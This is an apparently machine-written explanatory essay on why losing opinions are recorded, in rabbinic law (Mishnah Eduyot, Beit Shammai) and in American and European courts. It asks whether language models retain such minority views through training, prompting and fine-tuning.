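# Recorded Dissents as a Resource for Later Moral and Legal Change, in Law and in Language Models

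## Losing opinions that stay on record

A recorded dissent is an opinion that lost the vote or the argument but was written down with its reasons or its author's name. Rabbis and judges have both kept such records, and in some cases the law later moved towards the losing side. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, which includes losing opinions as well as winning ones. It is an open question whether the model retains the losing opinions in a usable form.

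One such opinion is in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic rulings from around 200 CE. Two early schools of rabbis, Beit Shammai and Beit Hillel, disagreed about when a man may divorce his wife. Beit Shammai allowed it only if he had found some unseemly conduct in her, probably meaning sexual misconduct. Beit Hillel allowed it even if she had only burnt his food. Both relied on the words "some unseemly thing" in Deuteronomy 24:1. According to the note in Posen Library's *Grounds for Divorce*, Beit Shammai emphasized "unseemly" and Beit Hillel emphasized "thing". Jewish law usually follows Beit Hillel, but the Mishnah gives Beit Shammai's ruling first and includes its proof from scripture.

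The other example is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the US Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to one, a Louisiana law that made railways seat Black and white passengers in separate cars. The majority wrote that if the separation implied that Black people were inferior, that was only because Black people chose to read it that way. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, answered that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black passengers out of the white cars, and wrote that "Our Constitution is color-blind". Teaching American History's *Plessy v. Ferguson* recounts that in 1954 the Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that separate public schools were "inherently unequal", and rejected any language in *Plessy* to the contrary. How much Harlan's dissent influenced that decision is disputed.

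### The Mishnah, the Talmud and the two schools

Rabbinic Judaism distinguishes the Written Torah, which is the Hebrew Bible, from the Oral Torah, the interpretation that teachers passed on to students by word of mouth. Nobody may add to the Written Torah, but the Oral Torah kept growing, according to Posen Library's *The Rabbinic Legacy*. The Mishnah is its first major written work. Rabbi Judah the Prince compiled it, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *What Is the Talmud*, and it covers subjects from farming and ritual to civil and criminal law. Later rabbis wrote two Talmuds as commentaries on it, one in Palestine (about 400 CE) and one in Babylonia (about 500 CE). The Babylonian Talmud became the standard text of traditional Jewish education. Much of its purpose was to work out halakhah, the law Jews are to practise, though it also contains stories, advice and a few medical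 cures.

Few people made these books. The Palestinian rabbis probably numbered no more than a hundred at their peak, around 300 CE, and centuries passed before rabbis had much authority over most Jews. In that respect the Mishnah is closer to the notes of a school of scholars than to the reports of a court that can enforce its rulings.

Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai (the "houses" of Hillel and Shammai) were schools named after two sages who lived at the end of the first century BCE and the beginning of the first century CE. The schools lasted until the early second century. Shmuel Safrai's *Bet Hillel and Bet Shammai*, an encyclopedia article, counts only three surviving disputes between the two men and more than 350 between their schools, most of them about prayers, tithes, marriage and ritual purity. A typical one concerns whether a woman may remarry when the only witness to her husband's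 death is an unidentified voice. Beit Hillel allowed it and Beit Shammai did not.

Rabbinic tradition calls Beit Shammai the stricter school, and in most of the disputes it was, but Safrai counts about fifty in which it was the more lenient. Readers also can't infer much about who benefits from a rule by knowing that it is strict. Beit Shammai's strict rule on divorce restrained the husband, and the Jewish Women's Archive's *Bet Hillel and Bet Shammai* argues that Beit Shammai was generally more lenient on matrimonial law, readier to trust a widow's testimony and to provide for her.

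For a time, people could follow either school, and families from the two schools went on marrying each other even though they disagreed about marriage law. It is uncertain which school was dominant before the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE. Stuart Miller (1987), in *Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai*, thinks the Shammaites were dominant by then, while Safrai mentions a single occasion on which they prevailed over their rivals and passed a set of restrictive decrees. Beit Hillel became dominant afterwards at Yavneh, the town where the sages regrouped. In a Talmudic story translated in Posen Library's *Hillel and Shammai*, a heavenly voice declared after three years of argument that "both these and those are words of the living God", but that the law follows the House of Hillel. Safrai doubts that the change happened all at once. He describes a process that lasted from 70 CE to about 135 and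 that the last followers of Beit Shammai strongly opposed. Later rabbis held that a Shammaite opinion "is no Mishnah" where it conflicts with a Hillelite one. Even so, they decided a few points Beit Shammai's way and left the rest of its rulings in the Mishnah.

### How an appeal court votes, publishes and overrules

An appeal court reviews the decisions of lower courts. Several judges hear each case, and the majority decides it. In the United States Supreme Court, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, the nine Justices meet alone after the lawyers have argued. Each gives a view without interruption, and then they vote, the Chief Justice first and the most junior Justice last. A Chief Justice who voted with the winning side chooses who will write the opinion of the Court. Otherwise the longest-serving Justice on that side chooses. Any Justice who disagrees may write a dissent.

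The Justices meet in secret, but their written opinions make their disagreements fully public, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works* notes. The Justices circulate drafts before publication, and on rare occasions a draft dissent persuades enough of them to become the majority opinion. A published dissent has therefore usually failed to persuade enough of the author's colleagues.

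The majority opinion becomes a precedent, which lower courts must follow and the Supreme Court itself normally follows too, under a doctrine called *stare decisis* (Latin for "to stand by things decided"). The dissent is not binding, though lawyers may quote it. A federal trial judge who relied on Harlan's dissent to strike down a railway law like Louisiana's in 1900 would have been disobeying the Supreme Court.

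Overruling is a court's decision that one of its own earlier decisions is no longer law. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported in 2018 that the Supreme Court wants a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", beyond disagreement with the old reasoning before it overrules a decision. The Justices consider how well the earlier decision was reasoned, whether lower courts can apply its rule, whether it fits with related decisions, whether people now understand the facts differently, and how many people rely on it. The Court is more willing to overrule its decisions about the Constitution than those about ordinary statutes, because Congress can rewrite a statute, whereas constitutional amendments have undone only five of the Court's precedents. *Brown* relied partly on a changed understanding of the facts. The Court held that modern authority supported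 its finding about the harm of segregation, whatever psychologists had known in 1896.

Overruling is rare. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, from April 2026, found that 236 of 29,202 rulings, less than 1%, overturned an earlier one. The count includes only cases in which a majority said it was overturning a decision or used equivalent language. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, while 58 years separate *Plessy* and *Brown*.

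A dissent can also defend the older rule against a majority that is changing it. In 2026 the Court voted six to three to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that limited the president's power to dismiss certain officials. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court in Review*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court was concentrating too much power in the executive branch. Her opinion is now on record, as Harlan's was, and nobody can yet know whether a later Court will rely on it.

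### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model on a corpus of text, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

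If a hundred texts in the corpus open the same way, and 95 continue with the majority's opinion and five with a dissent, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives the dissent a probability of 5%. If it gave the dissent no probability, its penalty would be infinite each time the dissent appeared. Different opening words change the frequencies, so after "Mr. Justice Harlan, dissenting", the dissent is the likely continuation. A real model only approximates this ideal, least accurately for things it has rarely seen.

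This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. The model retains some passages of the corpus word for word, but most of the text leaves only a trace in the weights, mixed with the traces of everything else and often without the author's name.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have people or another model compare or score the answers it produces. They adjust the weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that this kind of training often merges people's differing judgments into a single preferred response or reward signal. It is disputed whether the less popular answers then vanish from the model or only become rare.

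Users and developers can also change a finished model's answers through prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is gone. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen, usually small, set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effect carries over into every later conversation. A prompt that asks for Harlan's position can draw only on what the model retained from training and what the prompt contains. Fine-tuning on Harlan's opinions might bring out what the model had already learned about his position, or it might teach the position from scratch.

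### Three ways of having a view

People who say that a model "has" a minority moral view may mean any of three things.

A claim that a language model retains a losing opinion may mean that the model can recognize the opinion among several answers. For example, given the Mishnah's three rulings on divorce, it can pick out Beit Shammai's.

They may mean that the model can argue for the view on request. This is usually called steerability, and it is hard to show because an answer can change in response to a prompt and still rest on a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore judge it by whether the answer is faithful to the perspective the user specified. For example, a model that has absorbed only Beit Shammai's reputation for strictness could, when told to rule as the school would, be strict on everything and get the fifty or so lenient rulings wrong.

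Or they may mean default behaviour, which is how the model answers when the prompt asks for no particular point of view. A model asked the same question a hundred times may give one opinion ninety times and another ten. Wu and Bodhwani treat matching these proportions to those in some human population as a separate design aim. Default behaviour describes a model's output and doesn't establish whether the model believes anything.

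A judge in 1910 could have recognized Harlan's dissent and argued it well in a moot court while upholding every segregation law that came before him. A model can likewise recognize a minority view but fail to express it when steered, or do both and never express it by default. A latent capacity is an ability that is missing from default behaviour but appears after prompting or modest fine-tuning. Most claims that models preserve minority views are claims about latent capacity, so evidence about a model's default answers alone cannot settle them.

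### What the record might contribute

What does the written record of an outvoted opinion contribute when a norm later moves towards that opinion, and can a training corpus contribute the same?

One view is that recorded dissents give later reformers arguments they can use. The rabbis quoted in Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* hold a version of this view, explaining that a later court may rely on a lone opinion. In Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*, Rabbi Judah instead says that losing opinions are recorded to mark what was rejected. A third view is that a dissent matters only once others have changed the norm, and that it becomes famous because of that change.

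There are two main positions on whether language models keep minority moral views. One is that learning to predict text makes a model keep them, so that a prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring them out. The other is that training loses them, and that a model asked for them produces a caricature or rewords the prompt's own argument.

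## The case that dissents are recorded for later courts to use

The rabbis set out this view in Eduyot, a tractate of the Mishnah whose name means "testimonies." In its first chapter, they ask why rejected opinions should be recorded, first those of Hillel and Shammai and then those of any single sage who disagreed with the majority.

### Mishnah Eduyot 1:4-5, clause by clause

The question arises in a dispute over a ritual bath, which must hold a minimum amount of rainwater. Water drawn in a vessel can invalidate the bath if it gets in before the rainwater reaches that minimum. Hillel put the invalidating amount at one *hin*, and Shammai put it at nine *kav*, three times as much. Two weavers then testified that the earlier teachers Shemaya and Avtalyon had put it at three *log*, a quarter of Hillel's amount. According to Bankier, the sages in *Eduyot* adopted the three-*log* limit.

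In Eduyot 1:4, the rabbis ask why the opinions of Hillel and Shammai are recorded when both were rejected. They answer that the record teaches later generations not to insist on their own opinions, since "the fathers of the world" did not insist on theirs. OU Torah's *Eduyos 1:4-5* explains that both men gave up their views after hearing the weavers' testimony. The losing opinions are kept here as a good example, with no expectation that a later court will revive them.

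Eduyot 1:5 explains why one sage's opinion is recorded even though the law must follow the majority. A court that prefers the lone opinion "may depend on him". The reason given, which is harder to understand, is that no court may set aside another court's decision unless it is greater both "in wisdom and in number".

This permission applies to courts and may not extend to private individuals. Later in the same tractate, Akavia ben Mehalalel refuses to give up four rulings, even when his colleagues offer to make him head of the court. In the Posen Library translation, he tells his son on his deathbed to give them up. He explains that he heard the rulings from a majority of his teachers, but his son heard them from only one man and should follow the many.

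It is less clear how the reason in 1:5 supports the answer. If a later court must be wiser and larger than the earlier one whether or not a lone opinion was recorded, the lone opinion adds nothing to its powers. If a recorded lone opinion removes that requirement, the rabbis had no obvious reason to mention it. Commentators have proposed at least three solutions.

### How the record helps a later court

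One reading is that a recorded dissent exempts a later court from having to be greater than the earlier one. Under the English explanation on Sefaria, a later court can overturn a decision either by being greater in both wisdom and number or by relying on a recorded minority opinion. The explanation describes the answer as cryptic and notes that others read it differently. Abraham ben David of Posquières, a twelfth-century scholar from Provence, read the passage in much the same way in his commentary on Eduyot.

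On the exemption reading, a recorded dissent allows a later court to overturn a ruling that it otherwise could not. Suppose that forty scholars forbid something, and a century later a court of thirty less learned scholars thinks the ruling was wrong. The thirty may depart from it only if one of the forty disagreed and someone wrote his opinion down, in which case they may follow him.

Another possible reading is that a later majority may come to agree with the lone sage. It appears in a commentary printed under the name of Samson of Sens, a French scholar who moved to the Land of Israel at the start of the thirteenth century. According to the encyclopedia article *Samson ben Abraham of Sens*, his own commentary on Eduyot is lost and the printed one is not his. On this reading, the law will follow an opinion the many once rejected if the many in another generation accept it. This makes no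 exception to majority rule, because the opinion becomes law only once a majority holds it. The record matters because it puts the opinion before people who might never have thought of it. The weakness of this reading is that it leaves little role for the rule about greater courts.

Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century Italian commentator, applied that rule to courts that adopt a lone opinion. According to his notes, printed in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 5*, once a court has ruled with the individual against the many, only a greater court may later reverse it, as with any other ruling.

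A dissent is a source of authority on the exemption reading and a source of ideas on the agreement reading. An American dissent is closer to the agreement reading, since the Supreme Court may overrule even a unanimous decision without an earlier Justice's permission.

### Maimonides and Abraham ben David on the greater court

The exemption reading is hard to reconcile with the code of Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist. In his Laws of Rebels (translated in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*), a later court's powers depend on what the earlier court did. If the earlier court derived a law by interpreting the Torah, a later court that sees a reason to decide otherwise may do so, even if it is not greater than the earlier one. Maimonides cites Deuteronomy 17:9, which tells people to go to the judge of their own day.

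Decrees, edicts and customs follow different rules. If one has spread among the whole Jewish people, only a court greater in wisdom and number may annul it, even when the reason for it no longer applies. If a court issued a prohibition as a safeguard around the Torah and it spread, even a greater court may lift it only temporarily. If a decree never took hold, a lesser court may annul it. The *Sefer HaChinukh*, a medieval guide to the commandments quoted in Sefaria's *Rabbinic Goldilocks*, also applies the rule in Eduyot to prohibitions that have spread.

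A recorded dissent has no part in this scheme. A court can reinterpret the Torah without one, and a court that wants to annul a widespread decree must be greater than the court that issued it, even if a dissent was recorded. According to *Untranslating Maḥloqet* (2025), an article on rabbinic disagreement, Maimonides gave much the same reason for recording minority opinions as Rabbi Judah does in Eduyot 1:6, which is to stop them from returning.

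Abraham ben David wrote critical glosses on this code. He thought Maimonides too permissive about decrees that had spread, which he believed not even the prophet Elijah and his court could annul. He also thought Maimonides too strict about decrees whose reason had lapsed. After the Temple fell, Yohanan ben Zakkai had ended the practice of decorating the markets of Jerusalem with fruit, though he was not as great as those who began it. In the glosses and Abraham ben David's commentary on Eduyot, taken together, a recorded dissent allows a lesser court to reverse an earlier court's decision about what the law is.

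Commentators also disagreed about what "number" means. Every high court, or Sanhedrin, had seventy-one judges, so none could outnumber another. Maimonides therefore counted all the sages of the generation who accepted the court's ruling. Obadiah counted the students in the academy of the court's head, and Abraham ben David took the word to mean age.

Later rabbis used less freedom than Maimonides allowed them. The rabbis of the Talmud generally did not dispute the rabbis of the Mishnah, even over interpretation. When a colleague cited a contrary passage from the Mishnah against one of them, he had to answer that he was following a different early sage. Joseph Caro, the sixteenth-century commentator on Maimonides, suggested that when the Mishnah was sealed, people agreed that later generations would not argue with earlier ones, and that they did the same when the Talmud was sealed (translated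 in Ziring 2021, *The Halakhic Process*, a collection of sources for a class).

This habit is good evidence that dissents are recorded for later use. A rabbi of the Talmud who wanted to depart from the majority in the Mishnah needed a recorded minority opinion, and he could win the argument by producing one. But according to a student's report in Ziring's collection, Hayyim of Brisk, who died in 1918, held that the rabbis of the Talmud had the authority to disagree with the Mishnah and normally chose not to use it. If one of them knowingly disagreed, the law might still follow him.

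### Both schools' rulings as the words of God

If the majority was right, a later court that revives a losing opinion is reviving a mistake. But a passage in the Babylonian Talmud (Eruvin 13b) suggests that a losing opinion need not be a mistake. In it, a heavenly voice calls the opinions of both Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai the words of the living God. The Talmud explains that the law still follows Beit Hillel because its members were humble, studied Beit Shammai's opinions as well as their own, and even put Beit Shammai's first. The law needed one answer, but this explanation doesn't imply that Beit Hillel had the better arguments.

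Scholars disagree about how literally to take the voice. *Untranslating Maḥloqet* describes Hanina Ben-Menahem and David Kraemer as holding that the Talmud accepts several valid answers to some questions. Christine Hayes replies that the Talmud's rabbis tolerated more than one practice but still believed each question had one correct answer.

*Elu Va-Elu Divre Elokim Hayyim* (1992), an essay in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, collects older explanations. *Netivot haMishpat*, a commentary on the civil law, compares the student of halakhah to a diver who brings up worthless stones before he learns to recognize jewels. In this view, errors have value because they train people to find the truth. This supports studying losing opinions but hardly justifies a court in adopting one.

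Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, thought that when two rabbis disagree about what someone said, only one can be right. When they disagree about what the law should be, each from his own reasoning, both opinions can be the words of the living God, because each argument is sound in different circumstances. A later court may therefore adopt the losing opinion without implying that the earlier court was wrong.

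The case for keeping dissents holds whichever side of this dispute is right. If there are several valid answers, circumstances may change which of them is best, and if there is only one, the majority may have missed it.

### Relying on one sage in pressing need

In a parallel passage in the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, one reason for keeping lone opinions is that a later time may need them. The Talmud describes such a time in Berakhot 9a, which discusses how late a person may recite the evening Shema, the declaration of faith. In the Mishnah, Rabbi Eliezer allows it until the end of the first watch of the night, the sages until midnight, and Rabban Gamaliel until dawn. Rabbi Simeon ben Yohai allowed it even after dawn, until sunrise.

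Two scholars got drunk at the wedding of Rabbi Joshua ben Levi's son and came to him after dawn without having recited the evening Shema. He told them that they could rely on Rabbi Simeon's opinion in a time of pressing need, though they had caused the need themselves. This is a more modest use of a lone opinion than the one in Eduyot, because it helps someone out of an awkward position while the ordinary rule stays in force.

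The permission also has a limit. In a similar case in tractate Niddah, the Talmud objects that nobody could rely on a lone sage, even in pressing need, once the law had been decided against him. It concludes that the law in that case was still undecided.

Joel Sirkis, a Polish rabbi of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries known as the Bach, allowed reliance on a single authority against a majority where somebody would otherwise suffer a great loss. A critic quoted in Ziring's collection was "astonished", because the Torah commands judges to follow the majority. Another authority in the collection may answer this objection. He holds that scholars form a majority in the Torah's sense only when they have met face to face and voted. If a judge counts opinions in books, following the larger number is a sensible policy, but the Torah does not command it. On this theory, judges have more room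 to follow a lone author than a sage who lost a vote.

### Judges who wrote for a later court

The best-known judicial statement of this case comes from Charles Evans Hughes, in a book of lectures published in 1928, two years before he became Chief Justice of the United States. He called a dissent in a court of last resort "an appeal to the brooding spirit of the law", meaning that a later decision might correct the error the dissenter thought the court had made. He added that some dissents had already become law.

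Dissent was only beginning to be respectable when Hughes wrote. According to Bunk's book review *A Powerful, Forgotten Dissent*, the Court decided nearly all its cases unanimously until the early twentieth century because the Justices believed that dissents weakened the authority of its judgments. Louis Brandeis, a famous dissenter, wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly.

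William Brennan, a Justice from 1956 to 1990, answered this objection in *In Defense of Dissents* (1986). He agreed that a Justice should usually accept the Court's decisions. But he kept dissenting whenever the Court upheld a death sentence, because he believed that the Constitution forbade the punishment and that a Justice who thinks the Court has badly misread the Constitution owes it to the public to keep objecting. More immediately, he wrote, a dissent can expose flaws in the majority's reasoning, discourage lower courts from reading the decision too broadly, and suggest to lawyers other ways to reach the same result, such as state constitutions. He thought the most lasting dissents were those addressed to a future in which the country's moral standards had changed.

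Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Justice from 1993 to 2020, wrote in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* (2010) that some dissents address a later Court and others address Congress, which can change a statute without waiting for the Court to change its mind. She gave Benjamin Curtis's dissent in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, as a classic example of a dissent addressed to a later Court. Her own dissent in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007) addressed Congress. The majority held, five to four, that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over unequal pay because the law required her to complain within 180 days of the discriminatory decision. Ginsburg objected that employees can rarely discover unequal pay that quickly, and argued that each smaller paycheck was a new act of discrimination. Members of Congress quoted her in the debate, as Feldman shows in *Empirical SCOTUS*,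 and Congress changed the law in 2009.

The Court has used its own dissents in the same way. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) it upheld a law against sodomy, and Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. When the Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, quoted Stevens at length and wrote that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling in Bowers and should control here". Feldman finds the same practice in a 2019 case in which Justice Clarence Thomas drew on two dissents from the decision the Court was overruling.

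These cases support Hughes on one point, that later judges read dissents and use them in writing their own opinions. They are weaker evidence that the dissents changed anybody's vote, because a judge who has already decided to overrule a case has good reason to cite the judges who dissented from it.

### Mill on truths that people have to rediscover

John Stuart Mill (1859) gave a more general reason to preserve losing opinions in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought it sentimental to believe that truth always triumphs over persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that even if people extinguish it many times, someone will usually rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

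Mill's argument implies that truths tend to be rediscovered even without a record. A record speeds this up because later people can look them up, and the time saved can matter a great deal to people living under a bad rule. Mill was writing about persecution, though, which is different from being outvoted on a court.

Mill also thought that people should hear an opinion from someone who believes it and will defend it as well as possible, because opponents tend to state it weakly. This is a reason to publish a dissent in the dissenter's own words rather than the majority's summary of it. *Midrash Shmuel*, a sixteenth-century rabbinic commentary, comes close to Mill. In a passage quoted by Yeshivat Har Etzion, it holds that all the parties to a dispute deserve mention even though only one is right. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains that nobody can be sure his own opinion is correct.

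### What the view takes for granted

A dissent can help a later court only if someone recorded it. Rabbinic courts often left dissents out of their judgments. Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule* explains that judges wrote civil judgments in the name of the whole court, without saying how each judge had voted, and that the dissenting judge had to sign too. The lone opinions in the Mishnah come mostly from debates among scholars rather than from court judgments. In the United States, Justices who kept quiet for the sake of unanimity left no dissent for later courts to use.

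Someone must also find the dissent. This was easy for the rabbis of the Talmud, who knew the Mishnah by heart, and it is easy for American lawyers, because the Court publishes dissents together with the majority opinion. Feldman found that the Court's majority opinions in the 2016 to 2018 terms cited earlier dissents 83 times and earlier concurrences 111 times. In a concurrence, a judge agrees with the result but gives different reasons. It was harder for later halakhic authorities to find dissents. One in Ziring's collection, writing about the custom of following the majority of authors, wonders who has seen all the books and counted them.

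The dissent should also give reasons, though how much this matters depends on the reading of Eduyot. On the exemption reading, it is enough that someone disagreed. On the agreement reading, reasons matter more because the lone opinion has to persuade a new majority, but the Mishnah often gives only the ruling. According to *Elu Va-Elu Divre Elokim Hayyim*, Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin, a nineteenth-century head of the Volozhin yeshiva in what is now Belarus, thought that a rejected opinion remains valuable if it contains an idea. Rabbi Eliezer's time limit for the evening Shema contains the idea that "when you lie down" may refer to the hours when people go to bed rather than when they are asleep. The opinion that the Torah's ban on marrying Ammonites covers women as well as men contains no such idea, so it has no value if it is wrong.

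Finally, the dissent needs a body with the authority to adopt it. The Supreme Court has that authority over its own precedents, and Congress has it over statutes. Jewish law has had no Sanhedrin for many centuries, and on Caro's account the Mishnah and the Talmud can no longer be challenged. Moshe Shmuel Glasner, an early twentieth-century Hungarian rabbi, argued that writing down the Oral Torah had caused the problem. While it was oral, he thought, the sages of each generation could interpret scripture for themselves. Rabbi Judah the Prince and his colleagues allowed people to write it down to stop later generations from disputing their predecessors, and Glasner expected the old freedom to return only when the Temple was rebuilt and the teaching became oral again.

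## The case that dissents are recorded as rejected, or are better unpublished

Recording a rejected opinion can also help keep it out of the law. In Eduyot 1:6 Rabbi Judah, a second-century sage who lived before Judah the Prince, takes up again the question of why anyone records a lone opinion that the majority rejected. He answers that if somebody later says "Thus have I received the tradition", others can tell him that he heard the rejected opinion of a particular man.

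Because the rabbis taught by word of mouth, a student could easily learn a ruling that his teacher's colleagues had voted down, and later teach it in another town as the law. Obadiah of Bertinoro, in a note printed in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6*, imagines the man's astonishment at finding that nobody follows what he learned. If the rejected opinion was recorded, his new colleagues can name its author and explain that he was outvoted. Otherwise they could only reply that they had never heard of it, and he could answer that their own learning was incomplete.

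Rabbi Judah uses the record as much as a later court does, but he needs different parts of it. A court that wants to adopt a lone opinion needs the ruling and perhaps the reasons, while Rabbi Judah needs the author's name and the fact that the majority disagreed. Without those labels, which a language model may or may not keep, a rejected opinion looks like any other tradition.

It is unclear whether Rabbi Judah meant to contradict the previous mishnah, which lets a later court depend on a lone opinion. The Posen Library editor's note treats the two answers as contradictory, since Rabbi Judah's makes the Mishnah a "closed" work and the other makes it an "open" one. Abraham ben David also read the passage as a dispute. Mishnah Yomit summarizes several views, including Obadiah's, that Rabbi Judah was talking only about opinions that no court had ever followed. The *Tosafot Yom Tov*, a seventeenth-century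 commentary, objects that a court might still follow one of them in the future. It also cites Maimonides, who thought Rabbi Judah meant opinions against the widespread safeguards that no later court may repeal. Another commentator, the Mahariach, suggested that he meant opinions that sages had themselves given up. Rabbi Eliezer, for example, required fourteen meals in the sukkah, the booth used at the autumn festival, and later accepted the sages' view, but the Mishnah still includes his original ruling. The Mahariach doubted that there was a dispute at all, partly because both reasons are sound. His doubt is reasonable, since a judge can learn from the record that an opinion was rejected, and a later judge can use the same record to adopt it.

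### Who held which view

In the Tosefta, the names are the other way round. In Christine Hayes's translation, Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law*, Rabbi Judah wants lone opinions kept so that people may rely on them "if the times require it". The sages want them kept so that when one person declares something pure and another, following Rabbi Eliezer, declares it impure, people can tell the second person whose view he heard. Both answers come after an unattributed statement that the law always follows the majority and that the lone view is recorded to be negated.

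In the Mishnah, most rabbis want to leave lone opinions open to revival and Rabbi Judah does not. The Tosefta reverses these positions, although both collections took great care to record who said what. Unless Rabbi Judah changed his mind, at least one text is wrong about his view, and neither helps us decide which. Eduyot 1:5 is therefore weak evidence of what most rabbis thought dissents were for.

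The surrounding passages in the Tosefta fit the answer it attributes to the sages, because they show worries that gave people good reason to want every opinion labelled. It opens with the sages at Yavneh, who feared a time when people would look for a teaching and fail to find it, and when "no word of Torah will be like another". They decided to begin with Hillel and Shammai. Rules for people who receive conflicting rulings come straight after the passage on lone opinions. Someone who has asked one sage may not ask another, and if two sages disagree and there is no third to consult, he follows the stricter one.

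The commentary on Sefaria points out that in the Mishnah's version, Rabbi Judah's answer is itself a lone opinion, so on his own theory the Mishnah records it only as a rejected one. Those who gave the other answer have to allow that a later court might adopt his. The Tosefta's version avoids this irony because its lone sage thinks lone opinions can return, but that hardly makes it more likely to be accurate.

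### Rejected opinions in practice

The Talmud's treatment of Beit Shammai is the clearest case of a rejected opinion that stayed on record but lost its force. Berakhot 36b of the *Babylonian Talmud* discusses a young caper bush, because the Torah forbids eating the fruit of a tree in its first three years. Outside the Land of Israel, people could follow the lenient side of a dispute about the law within it. Mar bar Rav Ashi therefore threw away the berries but ate the buds, as Rabbi Akiva allowed. Ravina asked him why he did not follow Beit Shammai, who were unsure whether the caper was a tree or a vegetable, and eat the berries too. The answer was that Beit Shammai's view "is no Mishnah" when it conflicts with Beit Hillel's.

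Ravina had quoted the Mishnah correctly and applied an accepted principle. He was told that the principle covers Rabbi Akiva's disagreement with Rabbi Eliezer but not Beit Shammai's with Beit Hillel. Hadran's *Berakhot 36* explains that people treat Beit Shammai's opinion as if it were not in the Mishnah at all. But the Mishnah does include it, under Beit Shammai's name, and people could know to disregard it only because of the name. This is very close to the use Rabbi Judah describes.

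Beit Shammai held that people must lie down to recite the evening Shema and stand to recite the morning one, because of the verse's words "when you lie down, and when you rise". Beit Hillel held that the verse sets only the time and that any posture will do. In *Mishnayos Berachos Perek 1 Mishnah 3*, Rabbi Tarfon recalls that he once lay down on a journey to recite it as Beit Shammai required, which put him in danger from robbers. The sages told him that he would have deserved to die for going against Beit Hillel. Since Beit Hillel allowed any posture, the sages were evidently objecting to his reason for lying down.

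According to the explanation printed with the mishnah, Tarfon belonged to Beit Hillel's side and his reason was to satisfy both schools. A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Berakhot 1.4* suggests instead that he had begun his studies before the Temple fell, when Beit Shammai was ascendant, and was slow to give up what he had learned as a child. If so, he was the kind of person Rabbi Judah had in mind, a man acting in good faith on a tradition that others had since rejected.

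Akavia ben Mehalalel knew that others had rejected his tradition. His four rulings concerned two questions of purity, the wool of a blemished firstborn animal, and whether a female convert or a freed slave had to drink the bitter water given to women suspected of adultery. According to one account in the Mishnah, the sages excommunicated him and a court stoned his coffin. Rabbi Judah denied this and said they had excommunicated someone else.

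On his deathbed, Akavia told his son only that it is "better" to follow the majority, although the Torah requires it. Obadiah explains in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7* that Akavia's own tradition came from a majority, so his words counted as the words of many. The law follows him on none of the four rulings, but he never told his son that they were wrong. His advice depends entirely on how many people had passed each tradition on, so a student who follows it must know where an opinion came from as well as what it is.

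### Courts that publish no dissents

Rabbi Judah wanted the losing opinion recorded together with its defeat. Some judges would rather not publish it at all. In *The Bill of Rights* (1958), the American appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a bench's authority largely depends. He was discussing cases in which judges decide whether a legislature has gone further than they can tolerate, and he thought unanimity was especially hard to secure in them. *Plessy* was such a case. The Supreme Court under Earl Warren had the same worry about disunity when it considered school segregation, and it worked hard to stay unanimous. *Brown* has no dissent, so Southern officials who resisted it could not quote one of its Justices in their defence.

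The Court of Justice of the European Union goes further, publishing a single judgment without disclosing how its judges voted. Raffaelli (2012), in *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, a study for the European Parliament, found that seven of the 27 member states at the time never let judges publish separate opinions. Ireland allowed them except in constitutional cases. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* later listed six states with a complete ban: Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Malta.

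Raffaelli traces the practice of not publishing dissents to the idea that judges declare the will of the king, who can have only one will. French judges still swear to keep their deliberations secret "religiously". The reasons judges now give for the practice are newer. Publishing dissents could weaken the court's authority, because people may lose faith in a judgment if they can see that several of the judges thought it wrong. Secrecy also protects the judges. If nobody outside the court knows how a judge voted, no government can punish the judge for the vote, for instance by refusing to reappoint him.

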